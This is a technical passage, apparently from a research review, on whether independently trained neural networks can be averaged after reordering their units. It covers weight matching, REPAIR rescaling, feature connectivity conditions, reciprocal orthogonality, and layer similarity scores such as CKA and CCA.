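2. At each layer, hold the order of all the other layers fixed. Score every pair of units, one from A and one from B, by multiplying their incoming weights entry by entry and adding up the products, then doing the same with their outgoing weights.
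3. Solve the assignment problem for those scores and reorder the layer accordingly.
4. Repeat until a full round changes nothing.

Every change increases the agreement between the two sets of weights, and there are only finitely many orders, so the algorithm must stop, though possibly not at the best order. When Ainsworth and colleagues applied a random reordering, the algorithm recovered it exactly within three or four rounds. It took 3 seconds on a network with three layers of 512 units and 33 seconds on ResNet-50.

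The outgoing weights matter because incoming weights can be ambiguous. Suppose a layer has two units with almost identical incoming weights, but only the first affects the output in network A and only the second does in network B. An algorithm that looks only at incoming weights may pair A's useful unit with B's idle one. In an example from Ainsworth and colleagues, this error makes the averaged network return half the correct answer, while their algorithm finds the right pairing. Repeating the rounds also matters, since limiting the algorithm to a single pass cut the accuracy of the averaged ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 51% to about 7%.

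The third algorithm searches directly for the order that gives the best average, by minimising the loss at the midpoint between A and the reordered B. Gradient descent can't do this on its own because an order can't change by a small amount, so Ainsworth and colleagues used a straight-through estimator. The algorithm keeps an extra set of weights that can take any values and starts as a copy of A. At each step it uses weight matching to find the reordering of B closest to these free weights, and computes the loss at the midpoint between A and that reordered B. It then computes the gradient as if the free weights had been used in B's place, and uses it to update them. Over many steps the free weights move towards reorderings with a better average.

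This learned order gave the lowest barriers but took by far the most computation. It is also the weakest evidence for shared features, because the algorithm chooses an order by how well the averaged network performs. With so many possible orders, one might perform well without pairing similar units. Weight matching never uses the loss, so when it lowers the barrier, it does so by pairing units with similar weights. The difference in barriers between the methods was fairly small, which suggests that most of the improvement did not come from selecting for low loss.

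### How far the barriers fell

All three algorithms removed the barrier for networks with three hidden layers of 512 units trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With either weight matching or the learned order, the averaged network had a lower test loss than both originals.

When Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks, the merged network had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the originals. But it classified 98.31% of the test images correctly, slightly less than any of the originals (98.54% to 98.71%). Its loss was lower because it was less overconfident. A loss barrier of zero therefore does not rule out a small drop in accuracy.

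On CIFAR-10, reordering did not remove the barrier between ResNet-20 networks of normal width. The barrier shrank as the networks became wider and reached zero at 32 times the normal width, with 2,048 channels instead of 64 in the widest layers. No one had previously connected two independently trained ResNets without a barrier. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks by 67%. The averaged network was 51.01% accurate, compared with about 77% for a typical ResNet-50. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that wider networks would do better on ImageNet too.

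*BUMP* (2026) describes the Git Re-Basin result as limited to networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual with layer normalization, a step that rescales each layer's activations. This fairly describes the ResNet result, but the MNIST networks had ordinary widths and no normalization. All of these networks were image classifiers. *BUMP* credits the first such result for transformers to later work that used a broader class of symmetries.

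The dependence on width complicates the inference that independently trained networks learn the same features. Two ResNet-20 networks of normal width learn the same task and have similar training curves, yet their average performs poorly even after reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues suggested that either the algorithms fail to find a good order in narrow networks, or these networks correspond through something more general than a reordering, such as a linear mixture of units. In the second case, narrow networks could share features without having matching units. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) examines whether very wide networks need reordering at all.

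Connectivity also depended on how the networks were trained and for how long. MNIST networks failed to connect when the learning rate was too low with SGD or too high with another optimizer, Adam. Ainsworth and colleagues found no order that removed the barrier early in training, and connectivity appeared only gradually. This fits the idea that the networks become alike by learning. But Benzing and colleagues showed that an order found at the end of training can also connect the networks' starting weights, so the final pairing of units may partly reflect chance similarities between those random weights.

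Ainsworth and colleagues also trained two networks on different halves of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One half contained mostly images from the first 50 classes and the other mostly images from the last 50. Across all 100 classes, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original, as if each unit had combined what the two networks had learned. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *REPAIR* and added a control, in which they scaled down a single network's outputs for the classes it had seen too often. Either network corrected this way beat the best merged network, so the gain from merging is weak evidence that the merged units pooled knowledge.

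### Averaged units vary less than the originals

Jordan and colleagues asked why averaging deep networks worked so badly even after good reordering. They found that activations in the averaged network varied less and less across inputs in deeper layers, which they called variance collapse. In an averaged network with 35 layers, the last layers' activations were almost constant, so the network could hardly distinguish between images.

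The cause is easiest to see in the first layer, where both networks receive the same input. Let X₁ and X₂ be the weighted sums that two paired units compute before the nonlinearity. The averaged unit computes (X₁ + X₂)/2. If the two units have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of the averaged unit is

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ((1 + ρ)/2) · Var(X₁).

Units that respond identically have a correlation of ρ = 1, and their average keeps the full variance. Jordan and colleagues found that paired units typically had a correlation of only about 0.4, so their average keeps about 70% of the variance. Each later layer receives this weakened signal and weakens it further. If every layer kept 70%, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the measured variance in the last layers of VGG and ResNet-50 had fallen by more than a factor of ten.

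Their remedy, called REPAIR, multiplies each unit's activation by a constant and adds another constant. For a blend with share α of the second network, it chooses the two constants so that the unit's mean and standard deviation satisfy

mean(X_α) = (1 − α) mean(X₁) + α mean(X₂),
std(X_α) = (1 − α) std(X₁) + α std(X₂).

To correct the averaged network, Jordan and colleagues record the statistics of both original networks, add temporary normalization layers to the averaged network and run about 5,000 training images through it. They can then fold the corrections into the ordinary weights and biases, so the final network has the same design as the originals.

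| Averaged networks | Midpoint accuracy after reordering | After reordering and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 8 times normal width, batch normalization | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 8 times normal width, layer normalization | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | under 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, double width | under 1% | 64.2% |

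The original ResNet-18 networks were 95.5% accurate, so rescaling nearly closed the gap. On ImageNet, a barrier of 20.1 percentage points remained for ResNet-50 and 12.9 points for the wider version.

The two ResNet-20 rows help explain why Ainsworth and colleagues succeeded where earlier attempts failed. ResNets normally use batch normalization, which rescales each unit with statistics stored during training. In an averaged network, these statistics no longer match the activations, and the loss of variance builds up from layer to layer. Ainsworth and colleagues replaced batch normalization with layer normalization, which rescales the activations separately for each input and so probably stops the loss from building up. Their ImageNet networks kept batch normalization, but the stored statistics were recomputed after averaging, so the 51% result also involved a form of rescaling.

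### What rescaling implies about features

Averaging two units that respond identically does not reduce their variance, so the need for rescaling is evidence that the paired units differ. A correlation of 0.4 means that one unit accounts for only 16% of the variance in its partner, and it is below the 0.5 that Li and colleagues required to count two units as counterparts.

The success of rescaling shows that the averaged network had kept much of the information it needed. Rescaling multiplies a unit's weighted sum by a positive constant and adds a second constant, so the inputs that gave the highest values still do. It can't turn a useless unit into a good detector, but it can make a weak signal strong enough for later layers to use.

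The average of two units can resemble each of them more than they resemble each other. If the two units have equal variance and correlation ρ, their average correlates with each at √((1 + ρ)/2). This is 0.84 for ρ = 0.4, and 0.71 even for unrelated units (ρ = 0). Averaging two different units therefore doesn't destroy what either one responds to, so the mixture isn't useless. The network still has to separate the two signals later, which becomes harder as the units become less alike.

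Good averages needed both reordering and rescaling. When Jordan and colleagues rescaled averages of networks that they had not reordered, accuracy improved near either original network but stayed poor near the midpoint between them. In their comparison of first-layer filters in two ResNet-50 networks, some pairs look nearly identical, while other filters have no close match. A typical correlation of 0.4 may therefore reflect a mixture of shared and unshared units.

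REPAIR's rescaling also moves the averaged network off the straight line between the two originals, so a low barrier after REPAIR is not quite the same as linear connectivity. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge this but count their results as support for the conjecture that reordering removes the barrier. They add that some such correction seems necessary at practical widths unless the networks use layer normalization.

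### Activations inside the averaged network

Loss and accuracy describe only the end of the computation. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, compared the activations of the averaged network with those of the two originals at every layer. Let f_ℓ(θ) be the list of activations that a network with weights θ produces at layer ℓ for a given input. Two networks satisfy layerwise linear feature connectivity if, for every layer and every α between 0 and 1, there is a positive number c such that

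c · f_ℓ(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) = α f_ℓ(θ_A) + (1 − α) f_ℓ(θ_B).

Blending the weights then gives the same activations as running both networks separately and blending their activations, up to a scale factor c that was usually close to 1.

This property is stronger than a low barrier. When it holds at the output layer, the blended network's score for each class is a blend of the two original networks' scores. If both originals give the right class the highest score, so does the blended network. It can therefore be wrong only on inputs where at least one of the originals is wrong, so if each original has an error rate of at most ε, the blended network's error rate is at most 2ε.

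Zhou and colleagues tested pairs of networks that were linearly connected, either after reordering or because they had shared the early part of training. The reordered pairs included ResNet-20 networks at 32 times normal width and networks with three hidden layers trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. For each test image, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the blended network's activations and the blend of the two networks' activations. A similarity of 1 means the two are proportional. With blending weights α of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the similarities were close to 1 in nearly all layers and varied little between images. They were much lower for independently trained pairs without reordering.

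The result would be trivial if reordering had made the two networks' activations identical, since any blend of two identical lists is the same list. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues measured the cosine between A's activations and those of the reordered B. The cosines were clearly below 1, so matched units still responded differently to the same images even though the networks could be averaged successfully.

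Suppose that on one image a layer of network A has activations (3, 1) and the same layer of the reordered network B has (1, 3). The cosine between them is 0.6. If the averaged network's activations are (2, 2), they match the average of the two lists perfectly. The score for layerwise linear feature connectivity can therefore be perfect even when paired units differ greatly.

The control is limited because cosine similarity falls if two paired units detect the same thing with different strengths, as some of the horizontal-line units in AlexNet-style networks did. Such differences in strength may account for some of the remaining difference. They don't affect correlation, so they can't explain the value of about 0.4 that Jordan and colleagues found, although that value comes from other networks.

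### Two conditions that make averaging work

Zhou and colleagues proved that two conditions together are enough for layerwise linear feature connectivity in relu networks. The first, weak additivity, concerns the nonlinearity. If a and b are the weighted sums of two paired units on the same input, it requires

relu(αa + (1 − α)b) = α relu(a) + (1 − α) relu(b).

This holds if a and b have the same sign but fails if they have opposite signs. For example, with a = 2, b = −2 and α = 0.5, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. Weak additivity thus requires paired units to be active on the same inputs, which is a form of similarity, but they need not be equally active. Connected networks came close to meeting the condition, while networks that had not been reordered did not. The researchers measured the error over a whole layer relative to the size of its activations, so disagreements between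 weakly active units would have counted for little.

The second condition, commutativity, concerns the weights. Let H_A and H_B be the two networks' activations at one layer, and let W_A and W_B be the weights leading from it to the next layer. Commutativity requires

W_A H_A + W_B H_B = W_A H_B + W_B H_A,

so the total stays the same if the two networks exchange activations. Rearranging gives (W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B) = 0. The reason that this matters becomes clear from multiplying out what the blended network computes when it receives blended activations:

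(αW_A + (1 − α)W_B)(αH_A + (1 − α)H_B) = αW_A H_A + (1 − α)W_B H_B − α(1 − α)(W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B).

The first two terms on the right are the blend of what the two networks compute separately. The last term is the error from averaging, and commutativity makes it zero. By weak additivity, applying the relu to this blend gives the same result as blending the two networks' relu outputs. Both networks receive the same input, so the argument applies to each layer in turn, up to the output.

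Each of the simpler matching methods reduces one factor of this error. Weight matching makes W_A − W_B small, and activation matching makes H_A − H_B small. The product can be zero even when neither factor is. In the example with activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), suppose that a unit in the next layer has incoming weights (1, 1) in A and (2, 2) in B. It receives 4 in A and 8 in B. The averaged weights (1.5, 1.5) applied to the averaged activations (2, 2) give 6, which is halfway between them. The average works because the next layer uses only the sum of the two activations. The paired units respond differently, so the successful average doesn't show that they represent the same feature.

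Zhou and colleagues found that trained networks violated commutativity only negligibly compared with the distances between the two networks' weights and between their activations, which were often large. They suggest this is possible because trained weights and activations are approximately low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of their variation. Activations can then differ in many other directions with little effect on the next layer. Narrow networks and networks early in training often lack this structure, which would explain why reordering tends to fail for both.

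## Networks that can be averaged without having matching units

Two networks can average well even if their paired units respond differently, as long as the next layer is insensitive to the difference. Measurements show that a successful reordering does not bring most of the two networks' weights close together, although weight matching aims to do this. Other experiments have produced good averages from networks whose units hardly correspond at all.

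### Weight matching leaves the weights far apart

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured how much closer weight matching brings two networks. They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-20 classifiers on CIFAR-10, and plain fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). The table gives averages over five trials. A negative barrier means the averaged network had a lower loss than the originals.

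| Networks | Distance before reordering | Distance after weight matching | Reduction | Barrier at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 0.035 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 0.167 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | −0.183 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | −0.033 |

If the two networks had the same units in a different order, the right reordering would reduce the distance between them to zero. The actual reductions imply only a weak resemblance. For two lists of weights that have equal length and are uncorrelated before reordering, a 20.3% reduction corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.36 afterward, and a 6.6% reduction to about 0.13.

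Ito and colleagues also tested whether the barriers were low simply because the networks were close together. When two networks are close enough, the slope and curvature of the loss at each one predict the barrier between them. This calculation predicted a barrier of 7.5 for ResNet-20, where the measured barrier was 0.17, and 3.0 for VGG-11, where it was 0.04. The prediction was roughly right only for MNIST.

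### Weight matching aligns the strongest directions

Their explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each right singular vector vᵢ is a pattern of inputs, each left singular vector uᵢ is a pattern across the layer's units, and the singular value sᵢ is a strength. For an input z, part i adds uᵢ to the output, scaled by sᵢ times the amount of vᵢ in z. All the vectors have length 1, and the vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, as are the uᵢ.

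Reordering the units shuffles the entries of the singular vectors but leaves the singular values unchanged. In ten networks trained from different seeds, the singular values of the hidden layers were almost the same anyway, so the networks differed mainly in their singular vectors. Ito and colleagues showed that weight matching is equivalent to maximising, summed over all layers and all pairs of parts i and j,

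sᵢᴬ sⱼᴮ (uᵢᴬ · P uⱼᴮ)(vᵢᴬ · P′ vⱼᴮ),

where P reorders the layer's own units and P′ reorders those of the layer before. The singular values act as weights in this sum, so aligning two strong parts contributes much more than aligning two weak ones.

An example shows how this can work without bringing the weights close together. Suppose a layer in each network has one part of strength 10 and 400 parts of strength 1. The squared length of each weight matrix is 100 + 400 = 500. If the matrices are unrelated, the squared distance between them is 1,000 and the distance is 31.6. A reordering that aligns the strong parts perfectly and the weak ones not at all lowers the squared distance to 800 and the distance to 28.3, a reduction of 10.6%. Yet the two layers now give identical outputs for any input along the strong part's v.

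Real inputs come close to this case. Ito and colleagues found that the activations entering a hidden layer lie mostly along the right singular vectors with large singular values. Their alignment score R is 1 if all the singular vectors of two networks match and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Without reordering, R was almost zero. Weight matching raised it, and R was higher when they counted only singular values above 30% of the largest, but it still reached only about 0.2 for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. Activation matching gave very similar results.

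Removing a barrier by weight matching is therefore evidence that the networks share some strong directions, spread across their units in similar proportions. It is weaker evidence that individual units match, because a unit's incoming weights combine its share of the strong directions with its share of the many weak ones, and the weak ones mostly differ between the networks.

### An order learned from the loss needs no alignment

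Ito and colleagues repeated the experiment with a permutation of the units learned by minimising the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. The barriers were about as low as before, but the distance between the networks hardly changed.

| Networks | Barrier with learned order | Distance before | Distance after | Alignment R of strong directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.060 | 799.5 | 799.8 | 0.036 |
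| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.119 | 710.8 | 711.1 | 0.013 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | −0.342 | 121.9 | 118.3 | 0.081 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | −0.037 | 81.2 | 74.0 | 0.211 |

For the two deep networks, the search found unit orders that let the networks be averaged well without aligning their strong directions. The MNIST networks are a partial exception, with an R of 0.211. R compares weights, not responses, so some paired units may respond alike even when R is near zero, but the low barrier isn't evidence that they do.

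A third network helps distinguish the order found by weight matching from the learned order. Ito and colleagues reordered networks B and C separately to match A, then examined the line between B and C, which no algorithm had tried to connect. If the reorderings reflect something all three networks share, B and C should also match each other. With weight matching, the strong directions of B and C were partly aligned, and the barrier between them was smaller than with the learned order. The learned order seems to depend more on the particular pair of networks used to find it.

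### Very wide networks average well in any order

A more basic control is to leave out the reordering. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito and three colleagues trained networks 16 times wider than normal (32 times for ResNet-20) and averaged them with and without weight matching.

| Networks | Accuracy lost, no reordering | Accuracy lost, weight matching | Loss barrier, no reordering | Loss barrier, weight matching |
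|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 points | 0.0 points | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 points | 4.9 points | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 7.0 points | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 0.087 | 0.173 |

In three of the four cases, reordering made the average worse, although the results varied a lot between pairs. The averaged networks also kept high accuracy after a random reordering. This is expected, because the units of an independently trained network are already in a random order.

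The loss barriers in the table were measured after temperature calibration, which multiplies all of a classifier's class scores by the same positive number before converting them into probabilities. This changes how confident the network is, and so its loss, but not which class it chooses. The researchers picked the best multiplier on 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. Without calibration, the averaged networks had a much higher loss than the originals even when they were about as accurate.

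Two networks can average well even if they have no units in common. For example, networks A and B each have four hidden ReLU units. A uses only units 1 and 2, and B uses only units 3 and 4. All the weights of the unused units are zero.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | relu(x₁) | relu(x₂) | 0 | 0 | unit 1 − unit 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | relu(x₁ − x₂) | relu(x₂ − x₁) | unit 3 − unit 4 |

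Averaging halves the incoming weights of every unit in use, which halves its activation. It also halves the outgoing weights, so each network's contribution shrinks to a quarter and the averaged network returns (f_A + f_B)/4. Doubling this output gives the mean of the two networks' outputs, so apart from its scale, the averaged network is an ensemble of A and B. At (3, 1), A and B both return 2, and the averaged network returns 1, which doubles to 2. At (1, −2), A returns 1 and B returns 3, and the doubled output is 2.

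Averaging fails after weight matching, which pairs unit 1 with unit 3 and unit 2 with unit 4 because their weights are similar. The averaged units are then relu(x₁ − x₂/2) and relu(x₂ − x₁/2), with output weights 1 and −1. This network correctly returns 4 at (4, 0) but returns 2.5 instead of 2 at (3, 1), so multiplying its output by a constant cannot correct it.

### Reciprocal orthogonality

The general version of this example needs two conditions. One is weak additivity, which means that relu acts almost linearly on the two networks' weighted sums. The other is reciprocal orthogonality. Let z_A and z_B be the activations of one layer in each network, and W_A and W_B the weights leading to the next layer. Reciprocal orthogonality requires

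W_A z_B = 0 and W_B z_A = 0,

so each network's weights give zero when applied to the other's activations. If the averaged network's activations are proportional to z_A + z_B, the next layer computes

½(W_A + W_B)(z_A + z_B) = ½(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A),

and the last two terms vanish. In a network without biases, the two conditions together imply that the activations at layer ℓ of the averaged network are (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two originals' activations. The scale shrinks with every layer, which is why the output needs calibration. Zhou and colleagues' explanation for reordered networks does not apply here. Commutativity fails, because W_A z_B + W_B z_A is zero while W_A z_A + W_B z_B is not.

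In the wide networks, W_A z_B shrank relative to W_A z_A as width grew, in every layer after the input. Most units were almost inactive on all inputs, and the few strongly active units of one network overlapped less and less with those of the other. The researchers trace both effects to low-rank weights, but note that low rank alone doesn't force most units to be inactive.

They also calculated how well random numbers satisfy weak additivity. For two long lists u and v of independent, normally distributed numbers, the cosine similarity between relu(u + v) and relu(u) + relu(v) approaches

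(3/4 + 1/π) / √(1 + 1/π) ≈ 0.93.

A cosine of 0.93 is therefore not evidence that paired units are active on the same inputs. The wide networks scored even higher because their active units hardly overlapped.

Whether two networks can be averaged in this way depends on the task they learned and on weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small and tends to make weight matrices low-rank. Most of the experiments set its strength to 0.003. At 0.0001, the averaged VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks had large barriers, and neither condition held.

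### Reordering units to keep them apart

If networks can be averaged because their active units do not overlap, one could look for an order that reduces the overlap. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, did this. For each hidden layer, they looked for the order P that minimises the average over inputs of

‖W_A P z_B‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ z_A‖².

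The search is a quadratic assignment problem, solved approximately, one layer at a time. A second version uses weights instead of activations and needs no data. Weight matching puts similar units in the same position, whereas this search looks for a permutation that puts B's active units in positions that A's next layer doesn't use.

The table shows the accuracy of networks that the researchers trained on the same data from different seeds and then averaged.

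| Networks | Originals | No reordering | Weight matching | Orthogonality search, weights only | Orthogonality search, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.5% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11, normal width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times normal width, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 89.5% | 92.0% |

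Except on MNIST, keeping active units separate worked better than matching similar ones. For VGG-11, it needed no extra width. So a single pair of networks can have one order that brings similar units together and another that keeps active units separate, and both can lower the barrier.

The researchers then merged networks that had learned different tasks. One pair was a digit classifier trained on MNIST and a clothing classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST. In other pairs, one network had learned the first five CIFAR-10 classes and the other the last five. They added the reordered weights instead of averaging them, which keeps activations from shrinking from layer to layer. The outputs of the merged digit and clothing networks had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with those of the ensemble. On the split CIFAR-10 task with ResNet-20, the merged network reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 79.5%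 for the ensemble. Weight matching did worse than no reordering in all of these settings.

Adding weights takes the merged network off the line between the originals, so these results are not strictly about loss barriers. But they do show that networks can be merged successfully without sharing a task. A digit classifier and a clothing classifier may have some edge detectors in common, but most of their units seem unlikely to match.

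### Untrained networks can connect after reordering

The theorem of Entezari and colleagues on very wide random layers shows that matching units need not be a product of learning either. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Treat each unit's incoming weights as a point in a space with one dimension per input. Each network scatters h random points over the same region.
2. If h is large enough, almost every point from one network has a nearby point from the other, and one can pair them off so that nearly all the gaps are small.
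3. Paired units then have almost the same incoming weights, so they have almost the same activations, and so does the blend of the two units.
4. The outgoing weights need not match. Once the activations agree, the output is a weighted sum of the same numbers in both networks, so blending the outgoing weights simply blends the outputs.

In this case the units do match after reordering, but only because each network has so many random units that any unit in one is similar to some unit in the other.

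The required width grows very quickly with the number of inputs. With five inputs, placing one point in every cell of a grid with ten steps per dimension takes at least 100,000 units. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the theorem's error bound shrinks as h^(−1/1572), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound would take 2^1572 times as many units. The theorem therefore cannot explain why real MNIST networks of 512 units connect. Ainsworth and colleagues found no ordering of the units that connected such networks early in training. This suggests that training helped make them connectable, which is better evidence of learning than if they had been connectable from the start.

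### Solutions that no reordering can connect

Connectivity can also fail for reasons that have little to do with features. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering of units can linearly connect. These do not contradict the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues, which covers only solutions found by SGD. Ainsworth and colleagues left open how SGD comes to favour solutions that connect.

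They also pointed out that reordering and rescaling are not the only symmetries, since one can sometimes move a feature from one layer to another without changing what the network computes. Rescaling alone can keep two networks with the same feature from connecting. Suppose both networks have one input and one hidden ReLU unit. In the first, the incoming and outgoing weights are both 1. In the second, the incoming weight is 10 and the outgoing weight is 0.1. Both return x for every positive x, but averaging their weights gives 5.5 and 0.55, so the averaged network returns 3.025x. Reordering cannot remove this barrier because there is only one hidden unit. SGD would be unlikely to end up with the second network, though, because its weights are so unbalanced.

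### When a feature settles in the same unit

If each feature settled in the same unit in every training run, networks would need no reordering at all. Bürgin and colleagues call this property neuron identifiability. They studied layers in which the weights have the form

F + D ⊙ W,

where W is trainable, F and D are fixed parts of the architecture that are the same in every run, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In one such design, the architecture fixes a random subset of the weights and trains the others. Each unit has a different pattern of fixed weights, so swapping two units is no longer a symmetry of the network.

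This alone didn't make features settle in the same units. When Bürgin and colleagues set all the fixed weights to zero, effectively deleting those connections, the barrier between MNIST networks stayed high, and reordering the units reduced it about as well as in ordinary networks. Although the units were formally distinct, they were still nearly interchangeable on the data.

One of their examples shows why. Suppose that every input has the form (s, εs, t, εt), where s and t are independent. Unit 1 receives the first and fourth numbers, and unit 2 receives the second and third, so either unit can compute either quantity. Unit 1 needs a weight of 1 to compute s but 1/ε to compute t, while unit 2 needs 1/ε for s and 1 for t. With ε = 0.1, computing s in unit 1 and t in unit 2 takes a total squared weight of 1 + 1 = 2, and the swapped assignment takes 100 + 100 = 200. Training tends to produce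 small weights, so it should put s in unit 1 in every run. With ε = 1, both assignments have the same total squared weight, and chance decides between them.

Bürgin and colleagues define the realization cost of a function for a given unit as the length of the shortest trainable weight vector that lets the unit compute it. The swap cost of two units is the increase in their total squared realization cost when they exchange functions. If the fixed weights are large compared with the trained ones, the swap cost grows roughly with the squared distance between the two units' fixed weights, counting only directions in which the data vary.

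The number of such directions, k, therefore matters a great deal. With m units, the smallest gap between any two units' fixed weights scales as √k · m^(−2/k). For 64 units, the factor m^(−2/k) is 1/64 when k = 2 and about 0.77 when k = 32. When k = 2, the fixed weights are close together, and many units can be swapped with almost no effect. The researchers trained networks of 64 units with large fixed weights on artificial data and averaged pairs of them without reordering the units. Accuracy at the midpoint fell by 46.4 percentage points for k = 2, by 15.7 points for k = 8 and by 6.1 points for k = 32, though they tested only two pairs of networks for each k.

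They also checked whether the units corresponded by adding up the correlations of paired units for three orders: the best one that activation matching could find, the original order and a random one. With large fixed weights, the original order did almost as well as the best and clearly better than the random one, in both MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Averaging without reordering worked here because units in the same position did similar jobs. Ordinary very wide networks can have equally low barriers, but their original order is itself random, so it would do no better on this test than any other random order.

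Fixing some weights makes units identifiable but limits what a network can learn. The larger the fixed weights, the less a network can move away from them, and Bürgin and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network of this kind cannot approximate certain functions well. Some of the agreement between runs therefore comes from the fixed weights, which the designers chose and the networks share, rather than from what each network learned independently.

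### Controls for a connectivity result

Before a low barrier counts as evidence that two networks learned the same features, researchers would need to rule out the other ways of getting one:

- Average the same networks without reordering, using the same rescaling and calibration. Only the improvement over this baseline can be evidence for matching units. In the MNIST networks with 512 units, averaging without reordering already gave 93.4% accuracy, so weight matching accounted for about four points.
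- Choose the order without using the loss, or test it on a third network that played no part in choosing it.
- Repeat the procedure on untrained networks of the same width.
- Correlate the paired units' responses and compare the result with a random order.
- Apply each network's weights to the other's activations. An output close to zero means that the average is an ensemble of two separate networks.
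- Vary the width and the weight decay, since a barrier that is low only for very wide networks with strong weight decay may reflect unused units.

The MNIST networks of Ainsworth and colleagues do well on the first three. Averaging them without reordering their units worked much worse, weight matching didn't use the loss, and the networks did not connect early in training. Where researchers have compared paired units, the results are less favourable. In Jordan and colleagues' networks, the typical correlation between paired units was about 0.4.

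## Similarity scores for whole layers

Two networks can learn the same features even when their paired units correlate weakly, because one network may spread a feature over several units while the other represents it in one. To allow for this, many researchers compare whole layers. They run both networks on the same inputs and compute a single score from the two tables of activations, without matching individual units. The score depends heavily on which differences between the tables the chosen measure does not count.

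### Four measures and the changes that leave them the same

Let X and Y be the activations of one layer in each network, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each unit. Each column is centered by subtracting its mean.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the most permissive measure. It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The score is usually the mean of these correlations or of their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the score, because the set of possible weighted sums stays the same.

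Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is stricter. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX compares one unit from each network, by multiplying their activations on every input and adding up the products. The denominator scales the result so that identical layers score 1. One can get the same number by comparing inputs instead of units. In each network, take the dot product of the activations for every two inputs, which gives an n × n table of how similar the inputs look to that layer. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. Rotating a layer's activations leaves all the dot products unchanged, so it leaves CKA unchanged too.

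Procrustes distance also stays the same under rotations. It is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖_F over all rotations and reflections Q, after both tables X and Y are scaled to Frobenius norm 1. A distance of 0 means a perfect match.

Soft matching is the strictest of the four scores. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduced it to compare individual units in layers of different sizes. It assigns a weight to each pair of units, one from each layer, so that all units in the same layer have the same total weight. The score is the highest weighted average correlation possible under this constraint. For layers of equal size, it equals the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. Suppose that network Z contains the three units of X and the three units of Y, and that X and Y are uncorrelated. Semi-matching, which lets units share partners, gives a perfect score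 both to X and Z and to Y and Z. Soft matching gives each pair of networks 0.5, because half of Z's units have no counterpart in the other network.

An example with two units per network shows how much the choice of score matters. Network A's units have activations a and b, which are uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1. Network B's units have activations (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. XᵀX and YᵀY both equal n times the identity matrix, so the denominator of CKA is √2n · √2n = 2n². The four entries of YᵀX are n/√2 or −n/√2, and their squares sum to 2n². CKA is therefore 1, while the best one-to-one pairing of units has an average correlation of about 0.71. The table adds a third network, with activations 10a and b.

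| Measure | Stays the same under | A and B (rotated) | A and the third network (one unit rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotations and one overall change of scale | 1 | 0.71 |
| Procrustes distance | rotations and one overall change of scale | 0 | 0.67 |
| Soft matching correlation | reorderings, and a positive rescaling of any unit | 0.71 | 1 |

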